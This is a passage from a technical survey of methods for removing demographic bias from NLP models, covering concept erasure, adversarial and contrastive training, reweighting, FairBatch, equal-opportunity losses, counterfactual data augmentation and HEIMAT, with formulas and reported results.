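The same applies to SPLINCE, a more recent variant meant to preserve task information. According to *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, it requires zero covariance with the attribute, as LEACE does, and unchanged covariance with the task label. In the example, it would turn a vector into $(h_1-h_2,\,0)$, which keeps the covariance with the task label but also the extra noise. When the task label and the attribute covary with exactly the same direction, no projection can meet both conditions.

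On real data, removing the attribute lowers task accuracy more when the attribute and the task are more strongly correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets written in AAE. INLP lowered the sentiment classifier's accuracy by 1 point when that share was 50% and by 17 points when it was 80%.

Removing one attribute can also damage other information in the representation. In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an INLP-style projection to remove directions that predict age from face photographs encoded by CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space. They then trained linear probes for age, race and gender.

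| Age directions removed | Age probe | Race probe | Gender probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 71.4% | 94.7% |
| 5 | 30.0% | 69.6% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 29.6% | 30.8% | 55.5% |

Removing the first five directions halved the accuracy of the age probe and did little other damage. Removing the next five lowered that accuracy almost no further, but erased most of the information about race and gender in the vectors. This helps someone who wants to hide all three attributes, but the aim was to remove only age, and any other information along those directions was lost too. For this reason, running INLP until a probe's accuracy falls to chance can be a poor stopping rule.

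He and colleagues proved that part of the cost is unavoidable. Suppose that the task has two classes, $y=0$ and $y=1$, and that an eraser hides the attribute within each class, so that both groups have the same average vector $m_0$ in class 0 and the same average $m_1$ in class 1. Each group's overall average then depends on how many of its members are in each class, and the difference between the two groups' averages is

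$$\big[P(y=1\mid z=1)-P(y=1\mid z=0)\big]\,(m_1-m_0).$$

Hiding the attribute over the whole population requires this to be zero. If the label occurs at different rates in the two groups, the bracket is not zero, so $m_1$ must equal $m_0$. By the theorem of Belrose and colleagues, no linear predictor can then do the task better than a constant. In Moji's training data, 80% of the AAE tweets and 20% of the SAE tweets are happy, so the bracket has magnitude 0.6. An eraser for Moji can hide dialect either overall or among tweets with the same mood, but doing both removes the linear mood signal.

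The choice of which to give up depends on the fairness criterion. Erasure over the whole population gives the groups equal average scores, which is close in spirit to demographic parity. Erasure within classes gives the groups equal average scores among people with the same true label, which is closer to equal opportunity. Ravfogel and colleagues had already leaned towards erasure within classes in their classification experiments, where they trained each INLP probe on the members of one randomly chosen class, such as nurses.

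He and colleagues turned the idea into a closed-form formula, TC-LEACE, a version of LEACE that equalises the group averages within each class. They tested it on images, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to text, though the proof does not depend on the kind of data. Ordinary LEACE left attributes detectable within classes in celebrity photographs encoded by each of four vision models. The more strongly the task and the attribute were associated, the more an audit of the whole population differed from an audit within classes.

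Their medical test used chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which is strongly associated with that diagnosis. TC-LEACE recovered most of the linear task performance lost with LEACE. Among images with the same diagnosis, its leakage stayed within a margin of LEACE's that the researchers had set in advance. Fitting TC-LEACE requires a task label and an attribute label for every training example, but applying the fitted projection to new images requires neither.

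## Changing the training objective of a classifier

The erasure methods above delete part of a trained encoder's output. Objective debiasing acts earlier, during training, so the network may learn the task without relying on the protected attribute.

In most of the experiments below, the researchers freeze a large pre-trained model (DeepMoji for tweets, BERT for biographies) and train only two added layers of 300 units and the scoring layer on top. In those cases $h$ is the output of the second added layer, and "the encoder" means the frozen model plus the two added layers.

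### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes a probe part of the training process. A second classifier, the *adversary*, reads $h$ and predicts the protected attribute, and the encoder's weights change so as to make those predictions worse. If $\lambda$ is a weight that the experimenter chooses, the objective is

$$\min_{\mathrm{enc},\,W}\;\max_{\mathrm{adv}}\;\; L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\,L_{\text{adv}}.$$

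The adversary affects only the second term. Because of the minus sign, it maximises the expression by making its own loss small, that is, by predicting the attribute well. The encoder minimises the same expression by making the task loss small and the adversary's loss large.

The usual way to train both at once is *gradient reversal*. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, devised it for a different problem, getting an image classifier trained on one kind of picture to work on another. One training step goes as follows:

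1. The encoder turns a batch of texts into vectors.
2. The scoring layer predicts the task label from each vector, and the adversary predicts the attribute. A reversal layer sits between the vector and the adversary, and in this direction it passes the vector on unchanged.
3. Backpropagation works out how to change each weight to reduce each loss. The scoring layer and the adversary follow their own gradients in the normal way, so both get better at predicting.
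4. On its way back to the encoder, the adversary's gradient passes through the reversal layer, which multiplies it by $-\lambda$. The encoder therefore moves in the direction that hurts the adversary.

With learning rate $\mu$, the update for an encoder weight $\theta$ is

$$\theta\;\leftarrow\;\theta-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta}-\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial\theta}\right).$$

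As an invented example, let one weight control how strongly dialect words show up in $h$, with a gradient of −0.3 for the task and −0.5 for the adversary, so that raising the weight would help both classifiers. With $\lambda=1$, the combined gradient is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, so the step lowers the weight and the dialect signal fades. With $\lambda=0.5$, it is −0.05, and the weight keeps growing. The same happens for any $\lambda$ below 0.6, a threshold that depends on how useful dialect is for the task, which nobody knows in advance.

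Choosing $\lambda$ is much of the practical difficulty. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018) calls the method "hard to get right and often touchy", because training quickly diverges with the wrong settings. Adversarial training needs a task label and an attribute label for every training example, but the classifier needs neither label at prediction time, when the experimenter discards the adversary.

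### Why a new probe still finds the attribute

The attribute may remain in the vectors even if the adversary ends up guessing. To test this, Elazar and Goldberg trained a recurrent network from scratch to predict the mood of 166,000 tweets, with equal numbers of tweets for each combination of mood and dialect. They then froze the network and trained a new probe on its vectors, using the same architecture as the adversary and the same tweets.

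After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted dialect correctly for 49.0% of held-out tweets, and the new probe did so for 56.0%. A probe had reached 64.5% without adversarial training, so the method removed more than half of the recoverable signal, but it also lowered accuracy on mood by 2.7 points. On another 166,000 tweets not used in training, the probe reached 59.7%.

Adversarial training worked less well in two other experiments, where the task was to predict whether a tweet mentions another user. It lowered the leakage of gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%, and of age only from 59.4% to 57.3%. The adversaries scored around 50% in both experiments, so a developer who checked only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the vectors no longer revealed gender or age.

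Elazar and Goldberg looked for the cause of the leakage. They first considered overfitting, where the encoder and adversary remove the attribute perfectly from the representations of training tweets but fail on new ones. In that case a probe should do no better than chance on the training tweets, but it scored between 58.1% and 64.3% across the four pairs of task and attribute. To see which part of the network leaked, they swapped the word vectors and recurrent layers of a leaky encoder and a better-protected one. Leakage was 67.8% when only the recurrent layers came from the leaky encoder and 59.3% when only the word vectors did, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layers. Rare words also contributed. The tweets whose attribute the probes consistently identified contained rarer words, which presumably appear too seldom in training for the adversary to correct their vectors.

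The two identical classifiers probably give different results on the same tweets because the adversary trains on vectors that keep changing, while a new probe trains on fixed ones. The paper does not test this explanation. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for AAE tweets and −1 for SAE tweets, and the adversary has learned this rule. The encoder can make the rule useless by setting the coordinate to zero for all tweets. It can also overshoot and swap the signs, which makes the adversary wrong every time but keeps all the information. The adversary then has to relearn the rule, and the encoder can change the vectors again.

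Making the adversary stronger helped a little. Adversaries with 500 to 8,000 hidden units did no better on dialect than those with 300. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the mood classifier performed at chance. Training against five adversaries with different random starting weights lowered the new probe's accuracy to 54.8% but made training less stable, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task.

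### Adversaries that look for different things

Adversaries that differ only in their starting weights may all end up relying on the same clue. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, added a penalty that pushes them apart. Let $H_j$ be the table of hidden outputs of adversary $j$ for one batch, with a row for each text and a column for each hidden unit. The penalty is

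$$L_{\text{diff}}=\lambda_{\text{diff}}\sum_{i\neq j}\left\lVert H_i^{\top}H_j\right\rVert_F^{2}.$$

Each entry of $H_i^{\top}H_j$ is the dot product, over the batch, of the outputs of a unit in one adversary and those of a unit in another. The norm sums the squares of these entries. It is zero when every unit of one adversary is orthogonal to every unit of the other, so the adversaries have to detect the attribute in different ways. The encoder is then trained to increase their average loss.

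Training with three such adversaries on Moji reduced the gap between dialects in recognising one mood from 0.318 to 0.084, and the gap for the other mood from 0.484 to 0.247. The root mean square of the two gaps fell from 0.410 to 0.185, and accuracy rose from 71.6% to 74.5%. With a single adversary, the root mean square was 0.222 and results varied more between runs.

The method is supposed to work by removing dialect information from $h$, but a linear probe on $h$ still identified dialect 84.5% of the time, compared with 85.6% before. Leakage from the output scores fell further, from 70.1% to 61.1%. So the scoring layer used less of the dialect information, but nearly all of it stayed in $h$. Han and colleagues partly blamed the frozen DeepMoji encoder, whose own vectors leaked dialect 92.1% of the time, and concluded that adversarial training would have to update the pre-trained encoder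 too.

The extra penalty adds another weight to tune, $\lambda_{\text{diff}}$. Too small a value makes the method equivalent to the ordinary ensemble. If the value is too large, the adversaries are trained mainly to differ from each other and stop predicting dialect well, so accuracy falls and the gaps widen. Adversaries can also reduce the penalty by shrinking their hidden outputs towards zero.

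Adversaries are also slow to train. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, timed several methods on Moji, where ordinary training took 35 seconds. Training took 36 times as long with one adversary and 109 times as long, or over an hour, with three diverse adversaries. In that set-up, each adversary went through the data 60 times for every pass of the main model. On the biographies, where ordinary training took 16 minutes, it took only 1.3 times as long with one adversary and 2.4 times as long with three.

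### Contrastive losses

*Contrastive learning* shapes vectors by comparing pairs of examples, so it can mix the groups together without an adversary. Shen and colleagues developed two such losses in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* Both start from a standard loss that pulls chosen pairs together. For example $i$ in a batch, let $P(i)$ be the set of its chosen partners. With all vectors scaled to length 1,

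$$\ell_i=-\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{\exp(h_i\cdot h_p/\tau)}{\sum_{q\neq i}\exp(h_i\cdot h_q/\tau)}.$$

The fraction is large when $i$ is more similar to its partner than to the rest of the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sensitive the fraction is to differences in similarity. $L_{\text{con}}$ is the sum of $\ell_i$ over the batch.

The full objective uses this loss twice. In one term the partners are examples with the same task label, which draws happy tweets towards other happy tweets. In the other the partners belong to the same protected group, and the sign is reversed. The version for demographic parity is

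$$L_{\text{DP}}=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{con}}(\text{same label})-\beta\,L_{\text{con}}(\text{same group}).$$

For example, a batch might contain two AAE tweets and one SAE tweet, with $\tau=1$. If one AAE tweet has a similarity of 0.8 to the other and 0.2 to the SAE tweet, the fraction for that tweet is 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. If the two similarities are equal, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Training subtracts this loss term, so it favours the second case, in which dialect does not affect similarity.

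The version for equal opportunity makes the group comparison separately within each of the $C$ classes and averages the results:

$$L_{\text{EO}}=L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,L_{\text{con}}(\text{same label})-\frac{\beta}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}L_{\text{con}}(\text{same group, within class }c).$$

The group term now requires Nancy Lee's vector to mix with those of male nurses but does not constrain how it relates to those of male surgeons. This avoids a conflict in the demographic-parity version, where the two contrastive terms work against each other on Moji's skewed training data because separating the moods also separates the dialects. The conflict is similar to the one that He and colleagues proved for linear erasure. Yet Shen and colleagues found that the demographic-parity version consistently did better in their tests, so the theoretical match between a loss and a fairness criterion was a poor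 guide here.

Both losses need task and attribute labels only in training, and they add no parameters to the network. Their weakness is that they divide by the number of partners in the batch, which may be zero for a rare combination of labels. On the figures given earlier, female rappers make up about 0.03% of the biographies, so a random batch of 1,024 contains about 0.3 of them on average. The equal-opportunity loss therefore has nothing to compare a female rapper with unless the programmer builds batches specially. Leaving such cases out gives the smallest groups the least correction.

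### Finding biased examples without demographic labels

All of these methods need to know who belongs to which group. That information is often missing because few people disclose it and privacy rules restrict its collection. A developer also may not know which attribute to worry about. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) tried to do without this information in *MABR* (Multilayer Adversarial Bias Removal).

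MABR attaches a small classifier, a *bias detector*, to each layer of the encoder. The detector reads that layer's vector and predicts whether the main model will classify the example correctly. It never receives the task label. The reasoning is that if a detector can predict the model's success from one layer's output, without knowing the task, the example probably contains a shallow cue that the model uses as a shortcut.

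The main model and the detectors first train for one ordinary pass through the data. In every batch after that, MABR flags examples whose detector score exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 30% of examples fell outside it at the start. It also flags every example that the main model gets wrong, because detectors tend to pick out only the easy cases. An adversary at each layer then predicts whether an example is flagged, and gradient reversal trains the encoder to hide this. In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary would instead predict male or female.

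Hiding the flags can reduce demographic bias when the flagged examples overlap with demographic groups. If the model misclassifies many female surgeons, they will often be flagged, and hiding the flag removes some of the information that distinguishes them. The method would miss an attribute unrelated to the model's successes and failures.

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder on the dialect tweets and on the biographies. The results for BERT were as follows.

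| Version | Tweets, accuracy | Tweets, TPR gap | Biographies, accuracy | Biographies, TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 77.1% | 0.243 | 86.9% | 0.135 |
| MABR | 76.6% | 0.137 | 85.7% | 0.101 |
| MABR without multilayer detection | 76.8% | 0.145 | 85.9% | 0.128 |
| MABR without flagging errors | 76.8% | 0.139 | 85.8% | 0.119 |
| Same detectors, but upweighting flagged examples | 76.6% | 0.168 | 85.6% | 0.131 |

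On the tweets, MABR matched RLACE, which had access to the dialect labels and reached a gap of 0.140 at a lower accuracy of 73.9%. MABR gave similar results with a second encoder, reducing the gap from 0.261 to 0.126 on tweets and from 0.132 to 0.109 on biographies. With BERT, detecting bias at several layers mattered more for the biographies than for the tweets. With the second encoder, it mattered more for the tweets, where the gap rose from 0.126 to 0.162 without multilayer detection, compared with a rise from 0.109 to 0.121 on biographies.

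MABR's results are more convincing than the explanation for them. Yin and colleagues take the detectors' high accuracy, above 79% for BERT on the tweets, as a sign that the model relies on biased shortcuts. But BERT classified about 77% of the tweets correctly, so a detector that always predicted "correct" would score about 77% on similar data. A detector may also be recognising clear text, such as a tweet with an obviously cheerful word. Another drawback of MABR is its complexity, since it adds a detector and an adversary at every layer. And although training needs no demographic labels, checking whether it worked still requires them.

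### Reweighting and downsampling

Prediction-targeting methods try to even out the errors across groups rather than change the contents of $h$. The simplest, *reweighting*, corrects for skew in the training data. It multiplies each example's loss by the target share for its combination of label and group, divided by that combination's actual share. Moji has four combinations, so the target share for each is 25%.

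| Combination | Share of training set | Weight | Tweets | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, AAE | 40% | 25 / 40 = 0.625 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
| Happy, SAE | 10% | 25 / 10 = 2.5 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Sad, AAE | 10% | 25 / 10 = 2.5 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Sad, SAE | 40% | 25 / 40 = 0.625 | 40,000 | 25,000 |

Before reweighting, a classifier that ignored mood and answered "happy" to every AAE tweet was right 80% of the time in training. After reweighting, the tweets it gets right carry only half the total weight, so this shortcut does no better than guessing.

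*Downsampling* reaches the same balance by discarding examples. On Moji it would keep 10,000 tweets of each kind, 40,000 in all. In *Balancing out Bias*, Han and colleagues found that with fewer examples, training took half the usual time on Moji and a third of the usual time on the biographies. Reweighting took as long as ordinary training. Both methods need attribute labels for the training set and nothing extra after training.

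With more than two classes, the experimenter has to decide what to balance. Balancing the total number of men and women does almost nothing on Bias in Bios, where the overall split is already fairly even. *Conditional balance* evens out the genders within each occupation and keeps the occupations' relative sizes. Because 90.8% of nurses are women, it gives each female nurse a weight of 0.55 and each male nurse 5.4. *Joint balance* also equalizes the occupations, so each of the 56 combinations of occupation and gender gets the same total weight.

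The smallest group limits how much data downsampling can keep. Only 7.1% of the dietitians are men, so a gender-balanced sample can include at most 14.2% of the dietitians, and preserving the occupations' relative sizes means cutting every occupation to that percentage. That leaves about 36,500 of the 257,000 training biographies, close to the 37,000 that Han and colleagues report. Joint downsampling keeps fewer because it cuts all 56 occupation-gender groups to the size of the smallest. The training set has about 90 female rappers, which gives a total of about 5,000 biographies, as in their experiment. Accuracy was 82.3% with all the data, 79.4% after conditional downsampling and 66.1% after joint downsampling.

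Reweighting keeps every biography, but joint balance gives each of the 90 biographies of female rappers a weight of about 52, so any peculiarity of those texts has a large effect on the classifier. If a group is empty, the reweighting formula divides by zero, and joint downsampling cuts every group to zero. A programmer can skip the empty group, but then the training data contain no examples to teach the classifier to treat its members correctly.

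Both methods also assume discrete classes. For a task that predicts a number, such as how positive a text is, *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness* (Han et al.) sorted the training examples into equal-sized bands by their true values and used the bands as classes when defining groups.

Balanced data do not ensure balanced predictions. *Balancing out Bias* still reports a true positive rate (TPR) gap of 0.215 on Moji after reweighting. The pre-trained encoder is probably one source of this gap. When Han and colleagues merged DeepMoji's own emoji predictions into happy and sad, without training on the skewed tweets, the TPR for one of the moods differed by 0.18 between dialects. Overcorrecting with weights that made AAE tweets 40% of the happy tweets, instead of 50%, reduced the gap to 0.113 and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 74.5%. The right amount of overcorrection has to be found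 by trial and error, because it cannot be worked out from the label counts.

### FairBatch

FairBatch automates that search. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *FairBatch*, let the classifier's current errors decide how often training draws examples from each group. For happy tweets, let $\lambda$ now stand for the share of each batch that comes from happy AAE tweets. Happy SAE tweets fill the rest of the 50% reserved for happy tweets. After each pass through the data, the algorithm compares the two groups' error rates and makes a small adjustment of fixed size $\alpha$:

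$$\lambda\;\leftarrow\;\lambda+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\left(\mathrm{error}_{\text{happy, AAE}}-\mathrm{error}_{\text{happy, SAE}}\right).$$

In Moji, happy AAE tweets start at 40% of the training data and happy SAE tweets at 10%. If the classifier has a higher error rate on the happy SAE tweets and $\alpha$ is 0.01, FairBatch changes these shares to 39% and 11% for the next pass. Reweighting sets both shares to 25%, whereas FairBatch keeps raising the SAE share above 25% for as long as SAE tweets have the higher error rate.

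The method needs attribute labels during training. A programmer can add it by replacing the one line of code that selects batches. Roh and colleagues tested it on tabular data about 5,278 criminal defendants, where the task was to predict reoffending and the attribute was gender. It reduced their measure of unequal opportunity from 0.239 to 0.022, with accuracy unchanged at 68.1%.

They also proved that the procedure finds the best share to within $\alpha$. If the best share in the example were 25%, the procedure would need 14 adjustments. The proof assumes a single share to adjust, a loss that satisfies a condition related to convexity, and a classifier trained to its optimum between adjustments. Neural networks do not meet these conditions. With many classes there are many shares, and the original algorithm adjusts only the one with the largest disparity after each pass, so the shares for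 28 occupations may take a long time to settle.

FairBatch draws only from existing examples, so it repeats the same few texts when a tiny group needs a large share of the batch, and it can draw none from an empty group. On Moji, it failed to learn a usable classifier from 1,000 tweets or fewer.

### Equal-opportunity losses

That last result comes from Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training*, who put the fairness criterion into the loss itself. Let $L_{c,g}$ be the average task loss for people in group $g$ whose true label is $c$, and $L_c$ the average for everyone with that label. Their class-wise loss, EO-CLA, is

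$$L_{\text{CLA}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{c}\sum_{g}\left|L_{c,g}-L_c\right|.$$

With two groups, the distances of their average losses from the class average add up to the distance between them. The penalty for surgeons is therefore $\lambda$ times the difference between the average losses of female and male surgeons.

Training cannot directly minimise differences in true positive rate (TPR), because a count of correct answers has no useful gradient, so the objective uses differences in loss instead. For a surgeon, the usual cross-entropy loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to "surgeon". The average over a group is roughly $-\log \mathrm{TPR}$, so making the losses equal should make the TPRs roughly equal. In the earlier example, the TPRs of 60% for women and 80% for men correspond to losses of 0.51 and 0.22. *Fair Class-Incremental Learning using Sample Weighting*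 (2024) makes the same substitution and extends the argument to more than two classes.

The substitute can push the model in the wrong direction. Suppose that in a task with two classes, the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 for each of two male surgeons, and 0.99 and 0.40 for two female surgeons. It classifies both men correctly and one of the women wrongly. But the average loss is 0.67 for the men and 0.46 for the women, so the penalty pushes the model to lower the men's loss relative to the women's.

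A second weakness is that the penalty can give a group's loss a negative weight. In the total loss, a group's average loss normally has a weight equal to the group's share of the batch. EO-CLA adds $\lambda$ to the weight of the group that is doing worse and subtracts $\lambda$ from the weight of the other. On Moji, $\lambda=0.1$ lowers the weight of happy AAE tweets from 0.40 to 0.30 and raises that of the other happy tweets from 0.10 to 0.20. With $\lambda=0.5$, the weight of happy AAE tweets is −0.10, so training increases their loss and promotes fairness by making the better-off group worse off. In small classes, a much smaller $\lambda$ can do this. Male rappers are about 0.3% of the biographies, so $\lambda=0.01$ makes their weight negative whenever they do better than female rappers. FairBatch cannot produce negative weights, because it changes each group's sampling share, which cannot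 fall below zero.

An experiment by Shen and colleagues fits this account. They tested the two halves of the penalty separately on Bias in Bios, where ordinary training gave a TPR gap of 0.167. Adding weight to the worse-off group alone reduced the gap to 0.090, compared with 0.128 for the full penalty, although accuracy was 1.6 points lower. Removing weight from the better-off group alone increased the gap to 0.192 and reduced the macro F1 score, which combines precision and recall and counts all occupations equally, from 76.0 to 53.2. On Moji, where all four groups are large, the full penalty gave a smaller gap than either half.

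EO-CLA also ignores differences between classes. If the model is equally bad at recognising male and female rappers, the penalty for rappers is zero. The global version, EO-GLB, compares each group with the average over the whole batch:

$$L_{\text{GLB}}=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{c}\sum_{g}\left|L_{c,g}-L_{\text{task}}\right|.$$

Suppose both groups of rappers have a loss of 2.0 and the overall average is 0.5. EO-CLA adds no penalty, while EO-GLB adds $3\lambda$, which pushes the model to learn the neglected occupation. On the biographies, the two versions left almost the same TPR gap, but EO-GLB had a macro F1 of 75.1, versus 72.1 for EO-CLA. However, some classes are harder for legitimate reasons, and forcing all losses to be equal can worsen performance on the easier ones.

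Both losses need attribute labels in training and one extra hyperparameter, $\lambda$. Both succeeded on small samples of Moji where FairBatch failed. FairBatch did better on the biographies, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a known advantage of resampling over reweighting when training uses small random batches. Each average $L_{c,g}$ is computed from a single batch, so a group with no members in a batch has no average and gets no correction in that step.

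### Using the attribute openly

Every method so far tries to stop the classifier from using the protected attribute, or at least keeps it out of the input. The *gated model* in *Balancing out Bias* takes the attribute as an input. It has one shared encoder $E$ for everybody and an additional encoder $E_z$ for each group. The attribute works as a switch that selects the right one, and the scoring layer $C$ reads both outputs:

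$$\hat y=C\big(E(x),\,E_z(x)\big).$$

People in different groups may express the same thing differently. A phrase that signals a good mood in one dialect may be neutral in another, and a classifier that cannot distinguish the dialects has to score the phrase somewhere between the two.

Without reweighting, the gated model performs very badly on skewed data because the switch gives it direct access to the shortcut. On Moji, its TPR gap was 0.652 and its accuracy was 64.8%. Reweighting makes the shortcut useless, and the gated model trained with it had a gap of 0.138 and an accuracy of 74.9%, compared with 0.215 and 74.0% for reweighting alone. The gated network has three times as many parameters, but an ordinary network enlarged to a similar size showed no such improvement, so size does not explain the difference. Training took about as long as usual.

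Han and colleagues also found that they could adjust a finished model by mixing the two group encoders. On Moji, the mixture with the smallest gap had a gap of 0.071 and an accuracy of 73.5%, even without reweighting. It gave the other group's encoder a weight of 0.64 for tweets in one dialect and 0.99 for tweets in the second, so for the second dialect it used almost only the encoder trained on the first. The mixing therefore looks more like a correction that cancels the bias the model learned from the skewed data, and the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each encoder captures its own group's way of writing.

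The main objection to gated models is that the classifier has to know each person's group when it makes a prediction. Often nobody has that information, and asking for it or guessing it creates other problems. A gated model can also give two identical CVs different scores because one applicant is a woman. Depending on the country and the purpose, a court might treat that as discrimination, even if the model was designed to make outcomes fairer. Gating also doesn't work for people whose group is unknown or has no encoder.

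If every group encoder gets equal weight for everyone, the model needs the attribute only in training. On the biographies, this version had a TPR gap of 0.116 and an accuracy of 80.8%, compared with 0.160 and 82.3% for the ordinary classifier. On Moji, where the training data are much more skewed, its gap was 0.302.

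## Changing the training objective of a language model

The losses in the previous section mostly compare a classifier's errors across groups, so they need a task label and a group label for each training example. A language model learns from ordinary text, which has neither. It predicts missing words, and its loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to the words that actually appear:

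$$L_{\text{LM}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid \text{context}_t).$$

BERT predicts a word from the rest of the sentence, while a text generator such as GPT-2 or Llama predicts it from all the text before it. The correct word changes at every position and can be any of tens of thousands, so there is no single true positive rate to equalise.

Bias appears in the probabilities a language model assigns to words. *Robust Debias* (Gandhi, Singh and Hegde, 2026) gives the example "The doctor presented ____ research at the conference", where language models favour "his" over "her". In longer outputs, the bias may not come from any single word. *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) includes a request to describe a moral person, with a biased answer about someone who follows Christian values and goes to church regularly. No word in that answer is objectionable, but the answer makes morality depend on religion.

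### Counterfactual data augmentation

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) changes the training text but not the loss function. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) introduced it. The simplest version swaps the words in each of 124 gendered pairs and adds the altered copy of the text to the corpus. *It's All in the Name* (2019) gives the example of adding "the man cleaned the kitchen" to a corpus that contains "the woman cleaned the kitchen". The new sentence needs no labels because the model learns to predict the sentence's own words.

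Suppose a corpus contains ten sentences of the form "the nurse said that ____ was tired", nine with "she" and one with "he". The loss is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds nine copies with "he" and one with "she", so each pronoun now appears ten times and the loss is lowest at a probability of 0.5. The lowest average loss on the pronoun rises from 0.33 to 0.69 because it is harder to predict.

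Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) swaps gendered words to even out their counts, whether or not the original sentence fits a stereotype. A swap can therefore produce a sentence that is closer to the stereotype than the original. For example, *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) turns a sentence about a mother who works as a software engineer into one about a father who does.

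Most of the difficulty is in swapping gendered words correctly. "Her" can become "his" or "him", so a program needs to know the parts of speech to turn "her teacher was proud of her" into "his teacher was proud of him". An improved version also leaves gendered words alone when they refer to a named person, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth", but sentences about named people then keep whatever skew they had. Swapping without regard to meaning also produces nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example from earlier work in which a man has hot flashes from menopause. In French, changing *un infirmier compétent* (a competent male nurse) to the feminine means changing all three words.

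In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) train a model to write counterfactuals because a dictionary of word pairs cannot swap words it doesn't contain. More recent work on improving swaps includes *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). Some attributes are hard to change by swapping words. For example, a list of word pairs cannot turn a tweet in African American English into the same tweet in Standard American English.

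### Dropout

*Dropout* sets a random share $p$ of a network's internal values to zero at each training step and multiplies the rest by $1/(1-p)$ to compensate. It is a *regulariser*, meaning that it discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. BERT's usual dropout rate is 10%, and in 2021 Webster and colleagues proposed raising it to reduce gender bias.

The loss formula stays the same here too, but the random deletions add noise to it. If an internal value contributes an amount $a$ to the score for "she", dropout gives that contribution a variance of

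$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,a^2.$$

A single contribution of 1 to a score has a variance of 0.11 at a dropout rate of 10% and 0.25 at 20%. Ten contributions of 0.1 add up to the same score with a tenth of the variance. Training with heavy dropout therefore favours models that spread their evidence over many values, which should weaken a stereotype that rests on one strong cue. A stereotype that already draws on many weak cues would weaken much less.

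Dropout has the advantage of needing no word lists or labels, but without them it can't target specific associations. It acts on the link between "nurse" and "she" in the same way as on the link between "nurse" and "hospital".

### Losses that equalise predictions

A more direct approach is to write sentences that differ only in the group they mention and penalise the model for treating them differently. Auto-Debias, a 2022 method that Gandhi and colleagues describe, searches for prompts that make a model's predictions for "he" and "she" differ most, then trains the model to make those predictions more similar.

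HEIMAT is a recent method of this kind, from Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*. It gets its word lists from the model that it is about to correct:

1. Another language model, DeepSeek, fills in six templates to produce 20,000 prompts. One describes a long-haul truck driver and leaves a blank for the driver's gender.
2. The model under correction fills the blank, and HEIMAT keeps its five most probable words.
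3. Further prompts ask the same model for related words, such as opposites.
4. HEIMAT puts these words into otherwise identical sentences and compares what the model predicts next.

If $p_1,\dots,p_n$ are the model's probability distributions for the $n$ versions of a sentence and $\bar p$ is their average, the loss is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*:

$$L_{\text{JSD}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_{\text{KL}}(p_i\,\Vert\,\bar p),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}.$$

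In a hypothetical example, one sentence is about a woman in a hospital, another is about a man, and the only possible jobs are nurse and doctor.

| Probability of "nurse" for the woman | Probability of "nurse" for the man | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0.193 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.020 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |

In the first row, the average distribution gives "nurse" and "doctor" a probability of 0.5 each, so each sentence contributes 0.8 log 1.6 + 0.2 log 0.4 = 0.193 to the loss. Cutting the gap from 60 percentage points to 20 reduces the loss by about 90%.

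The last row shows a limitation. The loss is zero whenever the predictions match, however bad they are, so a model that answered every prompt with the same useless word would score zero. HEIMAT's loss has no term that rewards good language modelling, so the method relies on brief, gentle fine-tuning, which takes half an hour on one processor, to preserve the model's language ability. This seems to be enough, since BERT's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, was 79.2 before fine-tuning and 79.1 after.

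On CrowS-Pairs, where a score of 50 is ideal, BERT's gender score fell from 58.0 to 50.0 and its race score from 58.1 to 47.5. The Llama 2 model's gender score on StereoSet fell from 70.6 to 55.5. Lan and colleagues trained only on gender and race, but they report that scores for other kinds of bias also improved. BERT's scores improved in five of the seven other categories. Its religion score, for example, went from 71.4 to 43.8. However, its age score moved away from the ideal, from 55.2 to 63.2, and its nationality score also moved slightly away.

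A loss that equalises every prediction across groups would erase true differences along with the stereotypes. Lan and colleagues give the example that Christians are more likely than members of other religions to be found in a church. They leave telling true differences from stereotypes to future work.

### Training for the worst group

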